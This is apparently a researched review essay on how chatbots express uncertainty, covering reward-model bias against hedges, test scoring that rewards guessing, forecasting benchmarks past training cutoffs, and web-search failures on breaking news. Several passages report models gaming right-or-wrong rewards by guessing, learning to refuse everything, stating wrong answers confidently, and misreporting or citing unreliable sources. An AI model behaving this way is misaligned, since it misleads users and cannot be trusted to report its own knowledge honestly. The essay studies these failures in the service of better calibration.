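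Later work suggests that the bias can change which answer wins. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that an unbiased reward model should rank a correct answer without a hedge first, then a correct answer with a hedge, then a wrong answer with a hedge, and a wrong answer without one last. In its tests, the accuracy of reward models fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge. A correction based on how the reward model represents hedging reduced the bias in every model tested. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that raters miss more factual errors in assertive text. A confident mistake can therefore win a comparison because raters didn't notice it.

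*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), however, reports that reward models, and language models used as judges, choose vague answers more often than people do. This is compatible with a bias against hedges, because an answer can be vague without expressing doubt, as in "Port Ellery has seen a lively contest for mayor in recent years." A chatbot trained with such judges could learn to give answers that leave out both the facts and any sign of doubt.

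### Scoring that rewards guessing

Human preference is one pressure towards confident answers, and test scoring may be another. The bound based on facts seen only once in training explains why a base model invents details. Post-training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the chatbot's best guess at Whitlock's vote share has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining to answer scores 0. A guess with even a 3% chance of being right still scores higher on average than "I don't know", as does a guess with any chance at all.

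Guessing can raise a model's place in a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. One declines those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 12 more right and scores 72, because its 28 wrong answers don't lower its score. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer with invented details.

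They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, with 0 for "I don't know". An answer that has a probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Points lost per error | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
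|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the score of the model that guesses drops from 72 to 44, while the score of the one that declines stays at 60. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 confidence threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

Deducting points for wrong answers is an old idea, used in several national exams. Kalai and colleagues want AI researchers who apply it to state the confidence threshold in the test, so that the best policy at any setting is to answer above the threshold and decline below it. They also want the rule added to the main tests that companies compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if every other test rewards guessing.

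This argument about incentives is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from test scores. Training experiments give more direct evidence, because developers also use right-or-wrong scoring as a reward. *KARL* (2026) reports that such rewards improved accuracy but eliminated "I don't know" answers. The argument also better explains why models don't decline to answer than why they don't hedge. If a grader only checks the name, "I'm not sure, but perhaps Whitlock" scores the same as "Whitlock". The bias of raters and reward models is the more likely cause of the missing hedges.

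Announcing a penalty helps only if the model's estimate of its own chances is roughly right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, which is the 0.50 threshold in the table. They chose jobs so that each model could do about half. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the success rates they predicted, but those predictions were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. Feedback helped some models. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost nothing.

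### Comparing the wording with internal confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured the mismatch between what a reply conveys and what the model's probabilities support. For a reply with *n* claims, their score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

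Here dec is decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to claim *A<sub>i</sub>* from the wording alone, and conf is internal confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva used another language model to rate decisiveness and estimated internal confidence by sampling 20 more answers. "Dana Whitlock is the mayor", with a decisiveness near 1 and an internal confidence of 0.45, would score about 0.45. If the chatbot had written "I'm not sure, but I think it's Dana Whitlock", and readers had taken that to mean 50%, the score would be 0.95.

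To compare models, the researchers averaged the scores so that every level of internal confidence counted equally. A model that never hedges gets 0.5 on this average, because its score on each answer equals its confidence, and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1 averages 0.5. The five GPT and Gemini models tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. None of them hedged without being told to, although they were often uncertain. Instructions to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one set, but most scores barely changed. The models did start to hedge, but often on answers with high internal confidence, and they still stated uncertain answers flatly.

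The automated ratings of wording seem reliable enough. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.884 between a model's ratings of short texts and people's. Newer models haven't closed the gap. In 2026, Yona and colleagues put leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way. If "perhaps" always went with an internal confidence of 0.9, a reader could learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to hedge when uncertain, then calculated its average internal confidence for each hedge it used.

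Within one set of questions, these averages were fairly stable. For GPT-5, using a hedge's average from one half of the data to estimate the model's confidence on the other half gave an error of 0.11. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set of questions, the error rose to 0.26. So "probably" might mean one level of confidence on trivia, another on science, and presumably another on news. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so readers could learn little from whether the model used "probably" or "perhaps".

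Most models ranked their expressions in a similar order across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.39 for Gemini and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. Much of what a reader can learn from these models' wording is whether they hedged at all.

### Training a model to report its doubt

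One remedy is to correct the reward model. Leng and colleagues trained it further on replies with high and low confidence scores attached, so that it learned to favour high scores on good replies and low scores on bad ones. With Llama 3 8B, this lowered the calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary preference training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. A second method leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence before scoring a reply, then adjusts the reward:

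$$r = \hat{r} + w(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the score without the confidence statement, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and *w* sets the size of the adjustment. High confidence raises the reward for a better-than-average reply and lowers it for a worse one.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the scoring itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence *q*. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

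$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.27 when the model claims 90% confidence and 0.09 when it claims 30%. When the model's stated confidence matches the chance *p* that its answer is right, the average reward is *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This depends on the choice of penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest 30% answer would get about −0.31 on average and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0, so the model could increase its reward by being wrong on purpose.

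Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had incomplete evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | ECE, unfamiliar sets |
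|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The drop from 0.37 to 0.03 came with almost no loss of accuracy. The last column probably matters more for recent events, because news is always partly unfamiliar. An error of 0.21 is less than half of what the ordinary reward produced, but it is still large. The method trains the number a model gives, and the wording of its sentences may or may not change to match.

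The damage from right-or-wrong rewards may be smaller in commercial models. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to guess people's age at death and say how likely each guess was to be within a certain number of years of the correct age. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. Reasoning models are usually trained on questions with checkable answers, so one might have expected them to do worse. But Barkan and colleagues found that on programming tasks with many steps, reasoning models judged their chances of success no better than other models did. Companies rarely publish their full training methods, so it is hard to know what caused the difference.

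Other researchers reward models directly for declining to answer, much as Kalai and colleagues want tests to do. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

The reward for refusing to answer is hard to set, as *KARL* explains. Many training methods sample several replies to one question and strengthen those that score above the group's average. If three replies are wrong and score −1, while a fourth refuses and scores 0, the average is −0.75, so training strengthens the refusal. It would do so for any refusal reward above −1. Such groups are common early in training, when the model gets few hard questions right. The model can therefore learn to refuse everything before it learns which questions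 it can answer, and once every reply is a refusal, the scores no longer differ and it has nothing to learn from. *KARL* therefore trains the model to find answers first and to refuse later. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on models that search for information, instead gives refusal a higher reward on questions the model is unlikely to get right, and lowers the reward to stop the model from refusing too much.

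None of these rewards changes the wording of an ordinary answer, which is what most people read. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) presents a method that rewrites a finished reply so that its wording matches a calibrated confidence estimate. It reports substantially better calibration and faithfulness than prompting alone.

### Do people want direct answers?

Companies can reasonably object that people come to a chatbot for answers. The raters who marked down hedges were expressing a real preference, and in one experiment users preferred wrong answers to refusals. A chatbot that prefaces everything with "I may be wrong" is tiresome. Post-training can cause this problem too, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that the model sometimes became overcautious and hedged too much.

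But a model can match its wording to its confidence without hedging constantly. The measure that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024 penalizes needless hedging as much as missing hedging. A model that is 95% sure but words its answer as if it were 40% sure scores 0.45, the same as the flat claim about the mayor. Zhou and colleagues recommend that models speak plainly when they are confident and hedge without being asked when they aren't, with a stricter standard for serious uses than for entertainment.

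A model can also answer directly by giving only as much detail as it can support. "Whitlock won in 2022 with more than half of the vote" is useful, true and free of hedges. Current models may need training to do this, since telling them to give less specific answers when unsure left the 2024 faithfulness scores at 0.51 to 0.54.

This reply to the objection works better for invented details than for outdated answers. If a chatbot's wording perfectly matched the model's confidence, it would show doubt about the 53.8%. But it could still state Whitlock's outdated title without hedging, because the model's confidence in an outdated answer can be high.

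## How well calibrated are current models on events they could not have seen?

Most researchers who study this ask a model to forecast outcomes that became known only after its training cutoff and to state its confidence in each forecast. They then compare that confidence with the model's accuracy. In the test closest to everyday news, models were right about two-thirds of the time and overconfident by 5 to 16 percentage points. But someone asking for the name of Port Ellery's mayor doesn't want a forecast, so these results are only partial evidence of how a chatbot would handle that question.

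### Prediction-market questions

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, a benchmark of questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on future events. The test used 300 yes-or-no questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the five models' declared cutoffs. More than half were about sports, politics or elections. Nel told each model that it was an expert forecaster and should be calibrated, then asked it for some reasoning, then "yes" or "no", then the probability of "yes" from 0 to 100.

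The models answered 64% to 69% of the questions correctly. That isn't much better than the 60% they would have scored by always answering "no", since only 40% of the events happened. On the 24 election questions, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 75% of the time, less than the 79% it would have scored by always answering "no". Across all questions, the models were wrong 27% of the time when they were more than 90% confident.

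The paper's best-known result is that GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning, had by far the worst calibration. Its expected calibration error was 0.395, against 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison is probably unsound. Each model was supposed to give the probability of "yes", so a model that answers "no" should normally give a number below 50. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 once. It apparently reported its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. The calculation therefore counted a correct "no" given with 95% confidence as a failed 95% forecast of "yes".

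| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% | 191 | 177 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% | 204 | 42 | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% | 211 | 70 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% | 231 | 1 | 0.395 |
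| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% | 228 | 117 | 0.297 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model that mostly used the number as the prompt asked, so some of its lead in the last column may come from following instructions. The average confidence figures avoid this problem because they count both a 5 and a 95 as 95% confidence. By that measure, Claude is still the least overconfident, but Qwen3 is slightly worse than GPT-5.2, and the differences between models are smaller.

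The same confusion affects Nel's report that GPT-5.2 was right only 34% of the time in its highest confidence range. The 34% appears to be the share of those questions that resolved "yes". Judging by the paper's separate count of wrong answers, GPT-5.2 was right about 72% of the time when it was more than 90% confident, which is still poor. The Brier scores depend on the same numbers, so the claim that only Claude beat a constant forecast of 40% is also doubtful.

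### Scientific findings before and after the cutoff

KalshiBench covers only the period after the cutoff, so it can't show whether calibration was better before the cutoff. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers both periods. The researchers collected 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 and turned them into forecasting questions. The questions were about whether a finding would appear by a certain date, which of four methods would succeed, or when a result would come out. For 500 of the results, the researchers ran three models with and without web search and split the scores at each model's cutoff.

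On the multiple-choice questions about methods, answered without search, only DeepSeek R1 was noticeably worse calibrated after its cutoff, with its calibration error rising from 0.252 to 0.332. GPT-5.4's error barely changed, from 0.040 to 0.041, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.074 to 0.040. GPT-5.4 also chose the right method for 82% of the post-cutoff results, so a model can be both accurate and well calibrated about results it hasn't seen when the options give it enough to reason from.

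The yes-or-no questions help explain why the cutoff made so little difference. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 49% of those about findings from before its cutoff and 53% of those about later findings, when guessing would have given 50%. It had apparently learned little about many of the earlier findings, even though they were old enough to be in its training text.

(The questions weren't impossible. On 100 AI-related results, people given the same background material as GPT-4o, an older model, got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with its 52.5%. Those people answered after many of the results had come out, however. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some familiarity may have remained.)

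About 57% of the yes-or-no questions in the full collection were altered claims, for which the correct answer was "no". Search affected the true and altered versions very differently. The calibration errors below are for results published after each model's cutoff.

| Model | True claims, no search | True claims, with search | Altered claims, no search | Altered claims, with search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
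| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.039 | 0.211 | 0.527 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.221 | 0.061 | 0.564 | 0.546 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.448 | 0.127 | 0.193 | 0.219 |

(The caption of the published table doesn't match its columns, so this reading follows the order used in a neighbouring table.)

All the claims in a column have the same correct answer, so a model that tends to say "yes" will score well on true claims and badly on altered ones. Search seems to have made GPT-5.4 much more likely to say "yes". In one example, a paper concluded that interactions between metals dominate in certain catalysts. Wu and colleagues added a condition about particles smaller than 2 nanometres, which the paper's summary doesn't mention. GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered "yes", overlooking the added condition. Similarly, if someone asked whether Whitlock lost in June by 12 points, a chatbot might find reports of her defeat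 and accept the 12-point margin too.

However, some of these "yes" answers may have been right, because the altered claims only had to go beyond the paper's summary. For example, the catalyst theory might well hold for particles below 2 nanometres.

The researchers also tested search limited to information from before the cutoff, which helped much less than unrestricted search in predicting later results. On a scale from 0 to 1 for predicting publication dates, GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 without search, 0.31 with limited search and 0.75 with unrestricted search. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding the published result rather than from better forecasting.

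### Does more reasoning improve calibration?

Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but the test doesn't compare any model with and without it, and the main evidence is the doubtful error figure for GPT-5.2. The three models the paper describes as reasoning models (GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2) are still the most overconfident in the table. But the five models come from five companies and differ in many ways besides how long they reason.

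Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, used a better design for this question. They tested one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied only its reasoning budget, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid each label and asked the model to guess it.

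With no reasoning, the model got 41.7% of the labels right. A reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens raised accuracy to as much as 45.0%, but accuracy fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and was back at 41.7% with the maximum budget. The model's labels also became more overconfident, averaging 6% above the experts' labels without reasoning and 21.3% above them at 384 tokens. Overconfidence rose similarly in a second test, on how strongly experts believe that various substances cause cancer.

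This is good evidence that longer reasoning can distort a model's reading of how confident scientists are. It doesn't measure the model's confidence in its own answers. A model could overstate the scientists' confidence and still be quite unsure that it had guessed the right label.

Michael and colleagues did ask models about their own answers, following a plan they had registered in advance. On LifeEval, their test about ages at death, reasoning models had about a quarter of the calibration error of chat models. The test has an unusual advantage: the correct confidence for every guess is known. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and US life tables supply the true probability for a guess *k* and a margin of *r* years:

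$$P(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that someone of sex *s* who has reached age *a* lives to age *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that a person aged *i* dies before their next birthday. Changing the margin makes the question easier or harder without changing its subject.

The models adjusted their confidence too little as the margin changed. Their confidence averaged 34.2% for a one-year margin, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, where it was 92.0%. The five reasoning models' confidence tracked the true probability much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the six chat models. Both groups guessed ages almost equally well, so the difference was mainly in their confidence estimates.

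Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of memorisation in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from OpenAI's o3, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses. Claude Sonnet 3.7's calibration error was just 0.037 on the 692 responses with no sign of memorisation at all, so memorisation can't explain the whole advantage.

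The studies disagree partly because they measured different things and partly because they used different tasks. A model can work out a probability of death step by step, but it cannot reason its way to a vote share that isn't in its training text. Results from the same study by Michael and colleagues fit this explanation. The advantage of reasoning nearly disappears on questions that depend on remembering facts, which are more like questions about the news. On a set of science trivia, the reported calibration errors average about 0.06 for the reasoning models and 0.07 for the chat models. On true-or-false trivia, the averages are 0.10 and 0.12.

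The division between chat and reasoning models is itself uncertain. Michael and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, while Lacombe and colleagues count it as a reasoning model. It would be better to test one model on news from after its cutoff and vary only its reasoning budget, but none of these studies did that.

### Predicting an event and answering questions about it afterwards

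Suppose that in April someone asks a chatbot whether Mayor Whitlock will win re-election in June, and it gives her a 70% chance. In September, someone asks who the mayor is. Without search, the model has the same information as in April, so its confidence that Whitlock is mayor should still be about 70%. A model that forecasts well could therefore give a sensible answer about the present, such as "It was Whitlock in April, but an election was due in June, and I don't know the result."

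The model would first have to identify the question as open. "Will she win?" makes this obvious, and the KalshiBench prompt made it more obvious by describing the model as a forecaster. "Who is the mayor?" doesn't make it obvious, so a model could do well on KalshiBench and still name Whitlock with 95% confidence.

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of whether models decline questions that nobody can answer. If all the unanswerable questions are about the future, a model can get a perfect score by refusing anything in the future tense. To check whether a specially trained model had learned to do this, the study added answerable questions about the future and unanswerable ones about the present. The model answered 95.8% of the first group and declined all of the second, so it wasn't relying on tense alone. But it could also have relied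 on words such as "hidden" or "covered", which often appeared in the unanswerable questions but wouldn't appear in a question about a mayor.

Yes-or-no forecasts also give a model no opportunity to invent details. A model can give a reasonable probability that Whitlock will win and then invent a vote share when asked about the result. KalshiBench would detect a poor probability but not an invented vote share.

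The models in the scientific study tended to predict dates that were too late, by a median of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 13 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This result may carry over to news more directly than the study's others. If it does, a chatbot asked whether something has happened yet would answer "not yet" too often. That is an inference, since Wu and colleagues asked for dates and did not ask about events as if they had already happened.

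Unlike KalshiBench, LLMLagBench asks about news events as things that have already happened, which is closer to ordinary use. But it doesn't record how confident the models were, which KalshiBench does.

### Wrong answers and refusals without search

Closed-book tests, which give the model no search or other tools, ask about facts as settled and let the model decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The authors work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their prompt tells each model to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades the replies. With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* refusals, the main score is

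$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

A model gets a positive score only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. The "hallucination rate" counts wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A chatbot's hallucination rate can be very different from the share of its answers that are wrong. A model that answered every question and got 90% right and 10% wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

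In November 2025, only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus first at 4.8. A model that refused every question would have placed fourth. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* then reported a score of 13 for Google's new model. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33 by April 2026. On the company's leaderboard in autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra is first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 is second with 43.

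The published scores and accuracy figures are enough to work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Nov 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, Nov 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high), Nov 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
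| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), Apr 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 26% |

The 2026 rows are based on the assumption that the company still uses the same formulas. Artificial Analysis now labels the test version 1.1, so comparisons with 2025 are approximate.

Claude Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus because it has more knowledge. But when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one instead of declining about 73% of the time, against 49% for the older model. This hallucination rate matters for recent events because extra knowledge from before the training cutoff helps little with events after it. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer model, since the questions it still gets wrong are probably harder and may include more cases where confidence was justified.

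A low hallucination rate isn't enough either. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest rate in the table, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 1%. A model that small probably can't answer most of the test correctly, and it probably gets that figure by declining almost all of those questions.

These figures also don't directly measure how models handle events after their cutoff. Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned information that first became public in 2025. Because the prompt encourages refusals, people who ask without such an instruction may see fewer of them.

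How often a model declines to answer also depends heavily on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of a wide range of subjects. On LLMLagBench, the same model declined 95% of the questions about events after the last point at which its knowledge dropped.

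## Does live web search fix errors about the news?

Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't look anything up in either of those tests. With web search, a chatbot whose training text ends in April could answer a September question about Port Ellery by finding a report on the June election and naming the new mayor. This works only if the software starts a search, the search returns a current, reliable page, and the model reports that page accurately instead of relying on its training text.

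Small failure rates add up along the way. If each step succeeded in 90% of the cases that reached it, the chance of all three succeeding would be

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73$$

The 90% figure is only an illustration. A chatbot can also be right when the search fails if its training text contains the answer, but that seldom helps with an election held after the training cutoff.

### Deciding whether to search

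On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also tried Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. ChatGPT's reply included the sentence "That didn't happen." Perplexity's reply also rejected the premise and suggested that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini didn't make this mistake.

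Wired attributed the errors to training cutoffs (September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT) and called them expected behaviour. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the software had failed to start a search the first time.

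One retest is weak evidence, because far more coverage was available by 5 January and OpenAI could have adjusted ChatGPT after Wired's article appeared. But Claude and Gemini avoided the error on the same morning that ChatGPT made it, which suggests that usable pages already existed.

Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbots don't search for every question. Whether they search depends on the question's wording and context, and companies don't publish the details. "Who is the mayor of Port Ellery?" is a hard case because it looks like a question that old text could answer. Wired's question was hard because its premise contradicted the training text, which made it resemble the trick questions that a careful chatbot ought to reject.

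Perplexity's failure may have had another cause. A company spokesman told Wired that the question had triggered a "likely fraud" flag, which led the system to use less computing power on it. The reply described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so Perplexity may have had pages that were only weeks old but none from the day in question.

Columbia Journalism Review argues that when a company advertises live search, a chatbot's failure to search on a plain question about current events is a product defect. That seems fair. Wired advises users to remember that chatbots may have outdated information, but this leaves users to anticipate whether the chatbot will search, a decision they can't see or control.

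### Finding a current page

A search for Port Ellery's mayor would return four years of pages about Whitlock and a few about her defeat. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle such a mixture. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find facts that had changed, then had a language model write a question about each change, with a current answer and an outdated one, for a total of 96,124 questions. They also built a mock search engine that held both old and new versions of the articles.

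When the search engine ranked pages without regard to age, its top five results included a current page for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. Favouring newer pages cut the share of questions with an outdated result to 50%, but it also removed some current pages, so the share with a current result fell to 70%.

The researchers then gave three open models a few passages to read, always including one with the current answer. The prompt included today's date, each passage's last modification date, and an instruction to prefer the latest information. The table compares two sets of three passages, one where both extra passages were irrelevant and one where one of them contained the outdated answer.

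| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

(In the remaining replies, the model expressed uncertainty.)

One outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers in every model. Irrelevant passages did little harm by comparison. The largest model was still right 92.6% of the time when given six of them instead of two. A search that finds only outdated pages can be worse than one that finds nothing useful, because models given only outdated passages often gave confident wrong answers, while models with no useful passage were more likely to express uncertainty.

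Sorting the passages by date isn't a general fix, because the better order depends on the model. Llama 3.1 70B was right 88% of the time with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with the oldest first, at 64% against 41%.

These models date from 2024, and the largest did best, so current commercial models may do much better. The mock engine's outdated pages were earlier versions of the same articles. Ouyang and colleagues point out that outdated pages on the real web are more varied, which could make them easier or harder to spot.

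But commercial products have made the same kind of error. In an audit published in February 2025, the BBC put 100 news questions to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity. DIGIT reports that the BBC asked them to use its sources where possible and gave them full access to its news. Tech.co's *Study: Half of AI Answers About News Contain ‘Significant Issues’* describes two answers like those from Port Ellery. ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister after voters had removed him, and Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister long after she had left office.

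### Finding a reliable page

A recent page can also be wrong. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, online posts claimed that screenshots of flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane flying secretly to Iran. The flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, and none of them had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and monitors false claims, asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact.

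In *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's account of that month's tests, Talbot and Olson (2025) note that The Telegraph and News.com.au had also carried the story. NewsGuard considers both reliable, so trusting established outlets wouldn't have prevented the error. NewsGuard's staff caught it by checking the flight history and writing to the tracking website, which is more than a chatbot does when it summarises search results.

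Propagandists can also be the only people who have written about something. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated story that imitated a Romanian news outlet and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice, according to *Istraživanje pokazalo* on the Croatian news site tportal. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim, and several linked to the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites.

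Blocking known bad sites is only a partial fix. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites in March 2025, it cited the network's posts on the Russian platform VK instead. None of these stories is local news, but the same weakness could affect Port Ellery, where one bad page would be a third of the evidence if only three pages mention the June election.

### Reporting the page faithfully

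A model can have a good source and still misreport it. According to The Decoder, one of Gemini's answers in the BBC's audit stated that the UK's National Health Service advises people not to vape, when the service recommends vaping to smokers who want to quit. Perplexity's answer about the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley included fabricated details. Across the audit, 19% of the replies that cited BBC content contained factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. This figure is probably the closest measure of how often chatbots misreport their sources, though some of the errors could have come from other pages they used.

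Faithful reporting also includes accurate citations, which the Tow Center tested in February 2025 for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave eight search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They graded the 1,600 replies by hand and found more than 60% incorrect. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity's free version to 94% for xAI's Grok 3.

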